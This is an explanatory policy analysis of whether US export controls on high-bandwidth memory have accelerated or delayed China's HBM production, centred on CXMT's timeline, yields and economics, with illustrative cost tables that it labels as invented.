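# Whether US memory controls speed up or delay China's production of high-bandwidth memory

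## What HBM is, what the US restricts, and what "accelerate" means

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside a processor. Most leading AI chips use it. Since December 2024 the United States has barred the sale of HBM to China and tightened limits on the machines Chinese companies need to make their own. Some analysts think these restrictions have pushed China to build an HBM industry sooner than it otherwise would have, while others think they have set that industry back by years. They disagree partly over facts about Chinese factories and partly because people use "accelerate" to mean several different things.

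### Why an AI processor needs HBM

HBM is a form of DRAM, the fast working memory in phones, laptops and servers. NAND, the other main kind of memory chip, is for long-term storage. An AI processor must fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and for decades processors gained speed much faster than memory did. In their AI Frontiers essay *High-Bandwidth Memory*, Grunewald and Akula (2026) trace the name for this bottleneck, the "memory wall", to William Wulf and Sally McKee in 1994.

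Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can pass to the processor each second. Eight stacks of HBM3, one generation of HBM, together hold 128 gigabytes and deliver roughly 6.6 terabytes a second, based on the specifications in Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*. The processor can therefore read everything in that memory about fifty times a second. If a language model of the simplest design fills the memory, the processor has to read the whole model to produce each new fragment of text, so any one user gets at most about fifty fragments a second. Halving the bandwidth would halve that limit, however fast the processor is.

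Idle processors are also expensive. A modern AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a data centre may hold 100,000 of them, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Buyers on that scale will pay a lot to keep the chips busy. CSIS cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

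### How manufacturers build a stack

Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, divides HBM production into three parts: the DRAM dies, the base die and the packaging. A die is a piece of circuitry cut from a silicon wafer. Manufacturers make the DRAM dies much as they would for ordinary memory, but also etch narrow holes through them and fill the holes with a conductor to form through-silicon vias, the vertical wires of the stack. Zakaria reports that current vias are three to five micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep.

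The base die goes at the bottom and routes signals between the stack and the processor. The manufacturer then bonds the dies together. Samsung and Micron bond them one at a time with a film in between. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. This method is quicker and carries heat away better. Finally, a packaging company mounts the finished stack and the processor side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose fine wiring connects them.

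Stacks now have up to sixteen dies, and each added layer raises the chance that a stack fails. Suppose each layer has a 95% chance of being good and one bad layer ruins the stack. Then about 66% of eight-layer stacks work, but only about 44% of sixteen-layer stacks do. The share of stacks that work, called the yield, can matter as much for HBM as the number of wafers a factory processes.

The generations of HBM, in order, are HBM, HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines, each carrying 6.4 gigabits a second, for a total of about 0.8 terabytes a second. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 lines and reaches up to 2 terabytes a second, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). Micron advertises more than 2.8 terabytes a second for its version. With HBM4, most makers also switched the base die from a memory process to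 a logic process, the kind used to make processors.

SK Hynix, a South Korean company, produced the first HBM chip in December 2013 after developing it with the American chip designer AMD. Demand was low for years, and Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019, according to the Washington analyst Ray Wang in *Export Controls and HBM*. Today SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron account for 97% of HBM wafer production, by Grunewald and Akula's count. In *High Bandwidth Memory*, a July 2026 primer for the research organisation RAND, Freed, Pilz and colleagues still found only three companies producing HBM at a globally competitive scale. China's leading contender is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker. Wang wrote in December 2024 that CXMT had only recently begun mass-producing HBM2, a stage Samsung had reached in 2016.

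### The controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the export rules. Four dates matter most for memory:

- October 2022: The Bureau required licences for the export to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools for making advanced chips. For DRAM, "advanced" meant a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating features) of 18 nanometres or less. HBM itself stayed on sale.
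- December 2022: The Commerce Department put Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest NAND maker, on the Entity List, its register of organisations that need a licence, often refused, to receive US-controlled goods.
- December 2024: The Bureau banned most sales of HBM to China, placed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for through-silicon vias, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. YMTC's subsidiary XMC, which was developing HBM, was among them. CXMT was not. Sellers had until 31 December to comply with the HBM ban.
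- January 2025: The Bureau widened its definition of advanced DRAM, and so brought more Chinese memory factories under the tool restrictions.

The January change moved the limits considerably. In December the Bureau had replaced the 18-nanometre test with figures from an industry roadmap, including a memory cell size of 0.00194 square micrometres. It then found that real factories did not match the roadmap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reset the cell size to 0.0026 square micrometres, about a third larger, lowered the density threshold and, to target HBM, added a test for more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die.

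The ban on finished HBM, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), covers any stack whose bandwidth, divided by its area, exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. That included every stack then in production. A licence exception with a ceiling of 3.3 lets US and allied companies send stacks to packaging plants that such companies own and run, provided they track what comes back, but it does not help Chinese AI chip designers. CSIS, however, gives 3.3 as the threshold for the ban itself and concludes that China may still buy HBM2 under strict checks. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* likewise describes a ban on HBM2E and above.

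HBM packaged with a processor falls outside the ban because separate rules on AI chips apply to the combined product. Under the December 2024 rule, Nvidia could therefore still sell Chinese customers its H20, an AI chip that contains HBM3, but Huawei could no longer legally buy the same memory to package with its own processors.

The US bans sales of finished HBM to China, which is a product control, and limits the sale and servicing of equipment used to make memory, which is a tool control. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the two controls different purposes. Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM, so the product control was a way "to slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production", and its most obvious target was Huawei. The tool control is meant to impair the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry, the second of two objectives the Bureau announced in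 *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). It also protects the product control because, as CSIS points out, it makes little sense to refuse to sell China a chip while selling it the machines to make that chip.

The two controls have opposite effects on a Chinese memory company. The product control removes foreign competitors from its home market, while the tool control makes it harder to build anything to sell there. A claim that "the controls" speed up Chinese HBM may therefore be true of one and false of the other. The product control could even do what the Bureau wanted, by leaving Huawei short of memory for a few years, and still lead China to make its own sooner.

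### What "accelerate" could mean

In the loosest sense, "accelerate" means that China puts more money, engineers and wafers into HBM. In a stricter sense, it means that China reaches a milestone, such as a Chinese company's first volume production of HBM3, earlier than it would have without the controls (the counterfactual). It can also mean that Chinese makers meet a larger share of Chinese demand, or trail the leading companies by less, than they otherwise would.

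Effort can rise while dates slip and output falls. In this example, where the company and all figures are invented, a Chinese company starts work on a new HBM generation in 2024. The foreign leaders reached that generation in 2022. By 2029, Chinese buyers want the equivalent of 28,000 fully working wafers a month.

| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per year | $2 billion | $4 billion |
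| Total spending needed to reach volume production | $6 billion | $16 billion |
| Year of volume production | 2027 | 2028 |
| Years behind the leaders | 5 | 6 |
| Wafer starts per month in 2029 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Yield in 2029 | 70% | 35% |
| Equivalent in fully working wafers per month | 14,000 | 10,500 |
| Share of Chinese demand met | 50% | 37.5% |

The company under controls spends twice as much each year and starts 50% more wafers, so it has accelerated if measured by effort. But it has to use worse tools, redo failed runs and pay suppliers to develop substitutes, which raises the total cost from $6 billion to $16 billion. It also finishes a year later and sells less than it would have without controls.

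The time to a milestone is the total work divided by the work done per year. Controls raise both, and they cause delay when they raise the total by a larger factor than the annual work. Here the factors are about 2.7 and 2. Had the company tripled its spending, to $6 billion a year, it would have finished in about two years and eight months, four months ahead of the counterfactual. Export controls can therefore speed up or delay the milestone, depending on how much harder the missing tools make the job and how much extra effort the controls prompt. Some machines may also be impossible to replace in time at any price, in which case the extra effort would help little.

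The Chinese-made share of the HBM that Chinese companies buy is easy to misread. A fully effective ban on foreign HBM would immediately raise that share to 100%, even if Chinese factories produced no more than before. The useful denominator is the amount of HBM that Chinese companies would buy if they could get it.

The other is the gap to the leaders. In December 2024 Wang estimated that CXMT was six to eight years behind, and a few months later, in *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, that it was three to four years behind. The gap can hardly have halved in that time. The earlier figure compares the dates when each company began mass-producing HBM2, while the later one appears alongside CXMT's targets of making HBM3 in 2026 and HBM3E in 2027, so much of the change probably comes from the gap being measured differently. Even if the gap did shrink, it might have shrunk faster without the controls.

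Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell make a clear case in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls help China advance. They accept that the controls restrict China's access to the best technology in the short run. But they argue that the controls have also given Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips and equipment, which decades of industrial policy had largely failed to do, and that the American advantage may not last. They write about the chip industry as a whole and do not treat HBM separately.

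On the other side, Wang argues that the controls cannot stop Chinese firms but do force them onto "costlier, slower, and more challenging paths". Zakaria expects CXMT to keep advancing as far as a second-rate HBM4 and then run into serious trouble, mainly because it lacks the newest lithography machines and advanced base dies. Grunewald and Akula also think the controls are effective, and they attribute China's progress to gaps in them, such as the month's notice that let Chinese companies stockpile Samsung's HBM before the ban took effect.

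The two sides disagree less than they seem to. When the December 2024 rules came out, Rhodium Group thought that US controls had so far sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency, and described the new rules as a bet that they could still impair its production of advanced chips. Wang also expected the ban to steer Chinese chip designers towards domestic HBM and attract public and private money. Wang therefore accepted that the ban would increase China's effort, but not that China would catch up sooner. CXMT's own roadmap implied that it would take six to eight years to catch up with the most advanced HBM of the time, and Wang thought the tool restrictions could extend that.

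## What started China's HBM programme

Chinese companies were working on HBM well before the United States banned its sale to them in December 2024. They and the Chinese government made the main decisions in 2023, before the first known sign of a ban, so the ban cannot have started the programme. The US controls on AI chips and the AI boom are more likely causes. Their effects are hard to separate because the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the chips in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later.

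### Why CXMT left HBM alone

For most of its first decade, HBM looked like a poor business. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* (2025), AMD's first graphics card with HBM, launched in 2015, made little impression on the market, partly because the memory was so expensive. At SK Hynix, people avoided being assigned to the HBM team. Samsung gave up its own team because it had concluded that the market would not grow much, according to Hwang's *Samsung establishes HBM team to up AI chip production yields* (2024). In 2019, the year Samsung did so, HBM brought in 3% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue. S&P Global's *SK Hynix set to overtake Samsung* (2025) projected that this share would reach 42% in 2025.

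Wang thinks CXMT skipped HBM for the same reason, and blames China's late start on underinvestment more than on export controls. The dates support this, since the first broad US limits on tools for Chinese DRAM makers came in October 2022, more than six years after Samsung began mass-producing HBM2.

More basically, CXMT could barely make ordinary DRAM at a tolerable cost. It was founded only in 2016, and in 2023 it had less than 1% of the world DRAM market, according to Nikkei Asia's *China's CXMT aims to build country's first advanced memory chips for AI*. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) puts its gross margin that year at minus 113%, which means it spent more than two yuan to make each yuan's worth of memory it sold. CXMT therefore had little reason to attempt a harder product with few buyers.

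CXMT's engineers were nevertheless studying HBM. In their May 2024 Reuters investigation, *Chinese firms make headway in producing high bandwidth memory for AI chipsets*, Potkin and Baptista counted almost 130 CXMT patents on HBM: 14 published in 2022, 46 in 2023 and 69 in the first months of 2024. They concluded from these patents, and from others filed by Huawei and the packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics, that plans for Chinese HBM went back at least three years, to about 2021.

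Patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after it is filed. On that timetable, even a patent published in April 2024 would have been filed around October 2022, and nearly all of CXMT's HBM patents would predate the chip controls. Chinese applicants can ask for earlier publication, so some may have been filed later. Patents also cost much less than a production line, and companies file many that they never use.

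### What was under way before the ban

The earliest report of a government decision dates from August 2023, when *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post article by Che, cited industry sources as saying that the Chinese government had determined that the country must become self-sufficient in HBM. The sources called CXMT the best hope, thought it might need up to four years, and treated its participation as undecided. Nikkei Asia's sources said in early 2024 that CXMT had prioritised stacking DRAM since the previous year. CXMT had already received some American and Japanese equipment suited to HBM, and since mid-2023 the US government had been licensing some leading American suppliers to ship it chipmaking tools.

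Huawei's project also began in 2023. The Information first reported in April 2024 that Huawei was leading a state-funded group of chip companies that aimed to produce HBM by 2026. Reuters' summary of 25 April, *Huawei-led Chinese firms aim to make advanced memory chips by 2026* (2024), adds that the group included Fujian Jinhua, a memory maker under US sanctions. The group had built at least two production lines, which used different companies' memory chips and competed with each other.

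Three weeks later, on 15 May, Potkin and Baptista reported that CXMT had made sample HBM chips with Tongfu and was showing them to customers. They also found company records of a plant that Wuhan Xinxin (XMC) was due to start building in February 2024, designed to make 3,000 HBM wafers a month. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei and Wuhan Xinxin later denied developing HBM together.

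The reports of actual production are much less reliable. In early August 2024, several outlets reported that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM2. The claim appears to come from DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade paper, but below the headline, Wu's *Weekly news roundup* describes production lines still under construction in Beijing and Hefei. TrendForce's *ChangXin Memory Technologies in China Has Reportedly Begun Mass Production of HBM2* (2024) repeated the claim, qualified it with "if confirmed", and noted that it would put CXMT about two years ahead of expectations.

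Wang's statement in December 2024 that CXMT had recently begun mass production was probably premature. On 30 December, TrendForce's *Chinese DRAM Giant CXMT Reportedly Achieves 80% DDR5 Yield* (2024) relayed reports that CXMT was still sending HBM2 samples to customers and expected low-volume production by mid-2025. As late as September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that CXMT had "not shipped much HBM". So when the ban came, China had samples, some tools and unfinished production lines.

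| When | Chinese HBM work | US controls and signals |
|---|---|---|
| By about 2021 | CXMT, Tongfu and Huawei apply for HBM patents | Sanctions on Huawei already in force |
| October to December 2022 | | Controls on AI chips and DRAM tools; YMTC joins the Entity List |
| 2023 | Beijing decides on self-sufficiency in HBM; CXMT gives priority to stacking; Huawei's group starts work | Some licences for American tools to go to CXMT |
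| January to May 2024 | CXMT receives HBM tools and shows samples; Chinese companies stockpile Samsung's HBM | Signals of an HBM ban begin around March, by AI Frontiers' count |
| June to November 2024 | CXMT builds HBM2 lines and buys more tools | Press reports of planned HBM controls |
| December 2024 | CXMT still sampling HBM2 | HBM ban and new tool controls |

### Self-reliance, the AI boom and the chip controls

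China's government made self-reliance in chips a national programme in 2014, when it issued guidelines for the industry and set up the Big Fund, its main chip investment fund. That policy explains why China had a DRAM maker, CXMT, to turn to for HBM. State investors from the city of Hefei put up 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase of the project that became CXMT, according to Wang and colleagues. But the policy doesn't explain why Beijing settled on HBM in 2023, because it was equally in force in 2018, when CXMT was ignoring HBM.

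The AI boom better explains why China's HBM programme began. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in June 2022, and Nvidia used it in the H100, the processor that AI companies then rushed to buy. Samsung responded by setting up a new HBM task force of 100 people in January 2024 and a second team soon after. Nobody was threatening to cut off Samsung's supply of HBM, so it could return to the field for purely commercial reasons, and CXMT might have entered for the same reasons.

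CXMT's commercial case was much weaker, however. No leading foreign chip designer wanted the ageing HBM2 it was developing, which left Chinese AI chip designers. Their processors accounted for only about 1% of world HBM consumption in 2024, by Wang's estimate, and mostly used Samsung's HBM. Even in 2026, after years of rising AI demand, Wang and colleagues find that CXMT earns better margins on commodity DRAM than on HBM and gets more than three times as many bits from each wafer. CXMT's 2026 share prospectus does not mention HBM. A company that followed prices alone would probably have put HBM off for longer.

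The October 2022 chip controls gave Chinese HBM a bigger potential market. They stopped sales of Nvidia's best processors in China and sent buyers towards Huawei's Ascend processors. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them the 910B model. At four HBM stacks each, those processors used about two million stacks. The Information also provided direct evidence of motive when it described the Huawei group's purpose as developing alternatives to the Nvidia chips that China could no longer buy. The group started work within about a year of the controls.

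The controls did not create all of China's demand for HBM. The Chinese designer Enflame was using foreign HBM2 in a processor released in late 2021, and Biren used HBM2E in one launched in 2022, as Wang notes. A more serious problem with crediting the chip controls for China's HBM programme is that they created a need for HBM, but not for *Chinese* HBM. Until December 2024 most Chinese companies could lawfully buy Samsung's HBM2E, which was better than anything CXMT was likely to offer for years, so there was little obvious reason to pay to develop a worse version.

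Huawei had good reason to want Chinese HBM before the general ban. HBM makers use American technology, and US sanctions that began in 2019 already barred Huawei from chips made with it, as Reuters pointed out in April 2024. Huawei had therefore in effect been under a memory control for years. According to Patel and colleagues, it still got Samsung's memory through other Chinese customers, but it could hardly build a product line on the assumption that this would last. CXMT and the government most likely acted because they expected Washington to restrict HBM sooner or later.

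### The expected ban

According to AI Frontiers, the US government signalled an HBM ban for nine months before imposing it, which would put the first signal around March 2024. Public reporting started later. On 12 June, *US mulls gate-all-around, HBM export curbs* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Biden administration was considering controls on HBM. Bloomberg's *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China's access to AI memory chips* (2024) described the plan in detail on 31 July, and *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024) reported on 27 November that new rules could arrive within a week. Even a first signal in March 2024 would have come after Beijing's decision, CXMT's change of priorities and the start of Huawei's project.

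Chinese companies may well have guessed earlier that controls were coming. In early 2024 a chip executive told Nikkei Asia that CXMT was keen to secure HBM equipment "which isn't currently subject to export controls". CXMT was hurrying to get tools before its own technology was ready, which makes sense if it thought it might soon be unable to buy them. The DRAM tool limits of October 2022 and the listing of YMTC that December had given it plenty of reason to think so. This is the best argument that memory controls helped start the programme, though nobody outside the companies can say when they began to expect further controls or how much that affected their decisions.

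The effects of anticipating US controls are easier to see from spring 2024. Patel and colleagues write that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools that year because it expected to be added to the Entity List. According to reports that TrendForce relayed in December, CXMT began buying tools to produce HBM2 in the third quarter, just after the Bloomberg stories, although Nikkei Asia reported that some HBM equipment arrived earlier. Wu cited the expected ban as a reason for China's urgency. The state also created a third, larger phase of the Big Fund in May.

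Chinese companies also stockpiled finished memory. Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying more of Samsung's HBM since early 2024, and China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year, according to a source in Dawn's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024). Samsung had about 40% of the world market, so those purchases were roughly 12% of world HBM sales, far more than the 1% Wang thought Chinese processors were using. Much of the difference presumably went into storage, though the 1% may also be too low. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks acquired in total, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C processors.

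Hoarding tools and hoarding memory had opposite effects on China's HBM programme. Buying tools early helped CXMT build production lines that it might not have been able to equip later. But the stored Samsung memory was better than CXMT's HBM2, so Huawei had less need of a Chinese supplier while the stock lasted.

Forecasts of CXMT's first HBM production offer a rough test of whether anticipating a ban sped it up overall. According to TrendForce, Nikkei Asia's reporting in early 2024, before the known signals of a ban, implied mass production in one to two years, or between early 2025 and early 2026. At the end of 2024, after months of preparation for a ban, low-volume production was expected in mid-2025, which is within the original range. These are second-hand estimates from unnamed sources, and low-volume production is an easier target than mass production, but they give no sign that anticipation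 brought the date forward.

China's progress was also one of the reasons for the controls. People who described the planned controls to Bloomberg in July 2024 said the rules on DRAM and HBM equipment were meant to deter CXMT from advancing, and Bloomberg reported that CXMT could already make HBM2.

The US controls on AI chips and the AI boom were together the main cause of China's HBM programme. The earlier sanctions on Huawei and the fear of wider memory controls played a modest part, mainly by giving China a reason to want its own HBM while Samsung's was still on sale. The December 2024 ban played no part in starting the programme, but it contributed to the rush to buy tools that followed. If Washington had kept the chip controls and never threatened a general HBM ban, Huawei would still have needed memory that it could not lawfully buy, and its project would probably have begun in 2023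 anyway. Without the chip controls, Chinese companies would have bought far more of their HBM already packaged inside Nvidia's processors, and CXMT could have ignored HBM for some years longer.

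## How a ban on foreign HBM gives Chinese makers assured buyers

China's HBM programme began before the December 2024 ban, but the ban could speed it up by giving it customers. Chinese companies that design AI processors would normally buy HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Under the ban, they have to buy worse HBM from CXMT, buy from smugglers, or sell fewer processors. Orders to CXMT pay for production, and its engineers learn from each batch how to reduce waste in the next. CXMT's HBM might eventually become good enough to compete with foreign HBM on equal terms.

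Economists call this the infant-industry argument. A new manufacturer has high costs because it lacks experience, and it cannot gain experience because nobody buys from a high-cost manufacturer. Shutting out foreign competitors gives it buyers while it gains the experience to lower its costs. Governments usually protect their own industries this way, with tariffs or quotas, but US controls on HBM protect China's industry as a side effect.

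John Stuart Mill accepted the argument for protecting new industries in 1848, but only for industries that would eventually manage without protection. The economist Charles Bastable later added that the eventual gains must outweigh what protection costs in the meantime. Neither condition can hold unless protected sales lead to learning, and they might not. CXMT might learn just as much from test batches that it never sells. If its yields are low because it lacks the right tools, practice will help only up to a point. And a company whose customers have no other supplier may be under little pressure to improve.

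### CXMT's decision to sell HBM3E at low yields

The best evidence that the ban has created assured demand is CXMT's reported plan to start producing HBM3E even though only 20% to 30% of its chips were usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 28 October 2026) attributes the plan and both yield figures to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, but didn't give a volume. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation, and one source expected it to cost more than comparable foreign memory.

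In an open market, few buyers would choose memory that is both worse and more expensive. The sources said CXMT was going ahead because Chinese AI chip designers could not get enough advanced memory to raise their output. Many had turned to unofficial channels, where HBM can cost several times more.

CXMT had sent samples to several of these designers, which Reuters did not name. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, citing a story in The Information, reports that Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, and T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, were testing the memory. If the tests went well, the two companies could use it in commercial products in 2027. Testing samples costs little, however, and neither company is known to have placed a large order.

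China has probably begun producing HBM on a small scale. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported at the end of August that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. On 25 November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. On 5 December, Morgan Stanley told its clients that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM in November, with a yield of about 40%, according to *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026). CXMT has not confirmed any of this.

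The 40% figure is uncertain too. The Korean journalist 장 (2026) reports in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* that two days before Morgan Stanley's note, the Japanese bank Nomura had estimated a yield of about 25% after final testing. The banks may have measured at different stages, since counting good dies gives a higher yield than counting finished stacks. In June, Wang and colleagues modelled CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 with a yield of 35% for the dies and 70% for the stacking, which together give about 25%.

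Low yields are normal when production of a new memory starts. *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技, cites reports that Samsung and SK Hynix began making HBM3E in 2024 with yields of only 10% to 20%. Those reports are thin, but if they are right, CXMT's low starting yields are not unusual. Samsung and SK Hynix could sell HBM3E at such yields because their customers had no better memory to buy. CXMT is entering about two years later, when its rivals' yields are around 70%, but the ban puts it in a similar position inside China to the one Samsung and SK Hynix held worldwide in 2024.

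### What price makes a low yield pay

Suppose a manufacturer spends $70 on wafers, stacking and testing for each stack it starts. If 70% of the stacks work, each working stack costs $100. If only 25% work, each costs $280, because the manufacturer has to start 2.8 times as many stacks to get it. The dollar amounts are invented, but the 2.8 ratio follows from the yields.

Whether CXMT can recover its cost of $280 per stack depends on what else its customers can buy. Wang and colleagues put SK Hynix's gross margin in 2025 at about 60%. At that margin, a stack that costs SK Hynix $100 to make would sell for $250. CXMT's stack is slower, so a buyer free to choose either one might want 20% off, which would bring CXMT's price to $200. CXMT would then lose $80 on every stack and would need a yield of 35% to break even.

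Under the ban, the buyer's alternative to CXMT is a smuggled stack. If "several times more" means three times, that stack costs $750, and after the same 20% discount CXMT could charge $600. At a 25% yield, it would then make $320 on each stack, and it would break even at a yield of about 12%. In this example, the ban makes production profitable at a 25% yield, when it otherwise would not be. At a 40% yield CXMT would make a small profit even against open competition, so the protection matters most at the start, when yields are low.

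Chinese chip designers seem willing to pay such prices because they can't sell a processor without memory. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that in September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*, from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that the older Ascend 910C, which was already on sale, rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Buyers kept ordering, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, doubled its order from the smaller designer Iluvatar CoreX to 100,000 chips.

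Those higher prices are the cost of protection that Bastable meant. Chinese AI companies pay it now, and they also get fewer processors. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) notes that Cambricon's third-quarter sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened.

The ban accounts for only part of this demand. Memory is scarce everywhere, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would struggle to supply many new Chinese customers even if the law allowed it, so some Chinese designers would have turned to CXMT in 2026 anyway. But without the ban, they would have had some chance of buying foreign memory at the ordinary price, and CXMT would have had to consider that when setting its own prices.

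### Why CXMT would rather make commodity DRAM

Even if CXMT covers its costs on HBM, it would earn more by using the wafers for commodity DRAM. A wafer of HBM holds less than a third as many bits as a wafer of commodity DRAM, so HBM has to sell for more than three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue. Commodity prices are so high in the 2026 memory shortage that few HBM makers can charge that much more. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's gross margin on DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers, rose above 70% in the first quarter. SK Hynix, which depends most on HBM, had a lower operating margin that quarter (73%) than Samsung (81%) or Micron (84%).

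In the earlier example, CXMT spends $280 on each working stack of HBM at a 25% yield. If it spent the same $280 making commodity DRAM with a 70% margin, it would take in about $933. It would need to charge about $933 for the stack to make HBM equally profitable.

| Yield | Cost per working stack | Profit if foreign HBM is on sale (price $200) | Profit if foreign HBM is shut out (price $600) | Price at which HBM matches commodity DRAM |
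|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $280 | −$80 | $320 | $933 |
| 40% | $175 | $25 | $425 | $583 |
| 70% | $100 | $100 | $500 | $333 |

CXMT would do better to make commodity DRAM at every yield in the table, even SK Hynix's, if foreign HBM is on sale, but HBM becomes the better choice above a yield of about 39% if foreign HBM is shut out. These thresholds are rough, because commodity DRAM does not need stacking, so the prices in the last column should be somewhat lower, and a different smuggling price would raise or lower the threshold. Still, the example suggests why CXMT might hesitate at Nomura's 25% and expand willingly at Morgan Stanley's 40%.

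CXMT has given HBM very little of its capacity. Wang and colleagues estimate that HBM took about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 monthly wafer starts (2%) at the end of 2025. They expect HBM to take about 30,000 of 350,000 (9%) at the end of 2026, 55,000 of 420,000 (13%) at the end of 2027 and 100,000 of 500,000 (20%) by the end of 2028.

Diverting so many wafers is expensive. CXMT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $7.3 billion, or roughly $9,200 a wafer if it processed about 265,000 wafers a month. At that rate, 30,000 wafers a month would bring in about $3.3 billion a year as commodity DRAM. The shortage behind these prices will probably last. According to 林, Morgan Stanley expects world DRAM supply to fall about 17% short of demand in 2026 and about 15% short in 2027.

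Assured buyers alone may not persuade CXMT to give up that much revenue, so Wang and colleagues include government influence in their forecast. They regard CXMT as a strategic asset for the Chinese state, whose investment vehicles will hold well over 30% of the company even after its share listing, and they expect officials to press it to assign more wafers to HBM. This is a judgement, as no published order sets how many wafers CXMT must use. If they are right, part of the growth in Chinese HBM production after 2026 will come from state pressure rather than customers' orders, and the ban will have contributed to that part mainly by making the shortage more urgent.

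The pressure may also become less necessary if CXMT's yield improves. Morgan Stanley reports that CXMT is aiming for a yield of 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. At 50%, each working stack in the example would cost $140, and HBM would be as profitable as commodity DRAM at a price of about $467, well below the $600 that CXMT could charge in a closed market. CXMT would then have its own financial reason to expand HBM production, as long as foreign HBM stayed out.

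### Alibaba as shareholder and customer

Alibaba's cloud business is a major customer of CXMT and owns nearly 4% of the company. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is testing CXMT's HBM3E for its processors. Wang and colleagues conclude that CXMT's domestic sales are "effectively guaranteed", whereas Samsung's and SK Hynix's sales in South Korea were not.

Alibaba's stake in CXMT gives it almost no financial reason to overpay for memory. If Alibaba pays CXMT an extra $100, it gets back less than $4 through its share of the profit, and probably closer to $1, because outside investors own most of the economic interest in CXMT's factories. In 2025, only 1.87 billion of the group's 7.14 billion yuan in net income belonged to CXMT's own shareholders.

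Part-ownership is more likely to help by building trust. A chip designer that builds a processor around CXMT's HBM risks CXMT moving its wafers back to commodity DRAM when DRAM prices rise. CXMT risks improving its HBM only to lose its buyers as soon as they can get Samsung's. A customer that owns part of its supplier has more influence over how the supplier uses its wafers, and more reason to stay. That could make T-Head willing to order earlier and share more of its test results, which would help CXMT's engineers.

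But little of this depends on the ban. Nearly all the memory CXMT sells is commodity DRAM, which Alibaba may also buy from foreign companies. Alibaba would be a large customer with a stake in CXMT even if Washington had never restricted HBM. The ban matters for the much smaller part of the relationship that involves T-Head.

### Stockpiles and smuggling

Wang and colleagues think most Chinese chip designers would still choose foreign HBM3 or HBM3E if they could get it through any channel, and expect only Huawei, Cambricon and a few start-ups to adopt CXMT's HBM. For more than a year after the ban, the largest buyers could draw on the 13 million Samsung stacks they had stockpiled.

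How long the stock could last depends on the processor. Huawei's Ascends used about two million stacks in 2024, and at that rate 13 million would have lasted more than six years. But the 910C needs eight stacks, twice as many as the 910B, so making 910Cs at a rate of 800,000 a year would use up the stock in about two years. As late as February 2026, AI Frontiers found that Huawei was relying mainly on stockpiled foreign HBM. By September, designers were raising prices because memory had become expensive, which suggests that the stock was running low or no longer suited their newer processors. CXMT's assured demand therefore became strong only in 2026, well over a year after the ban.

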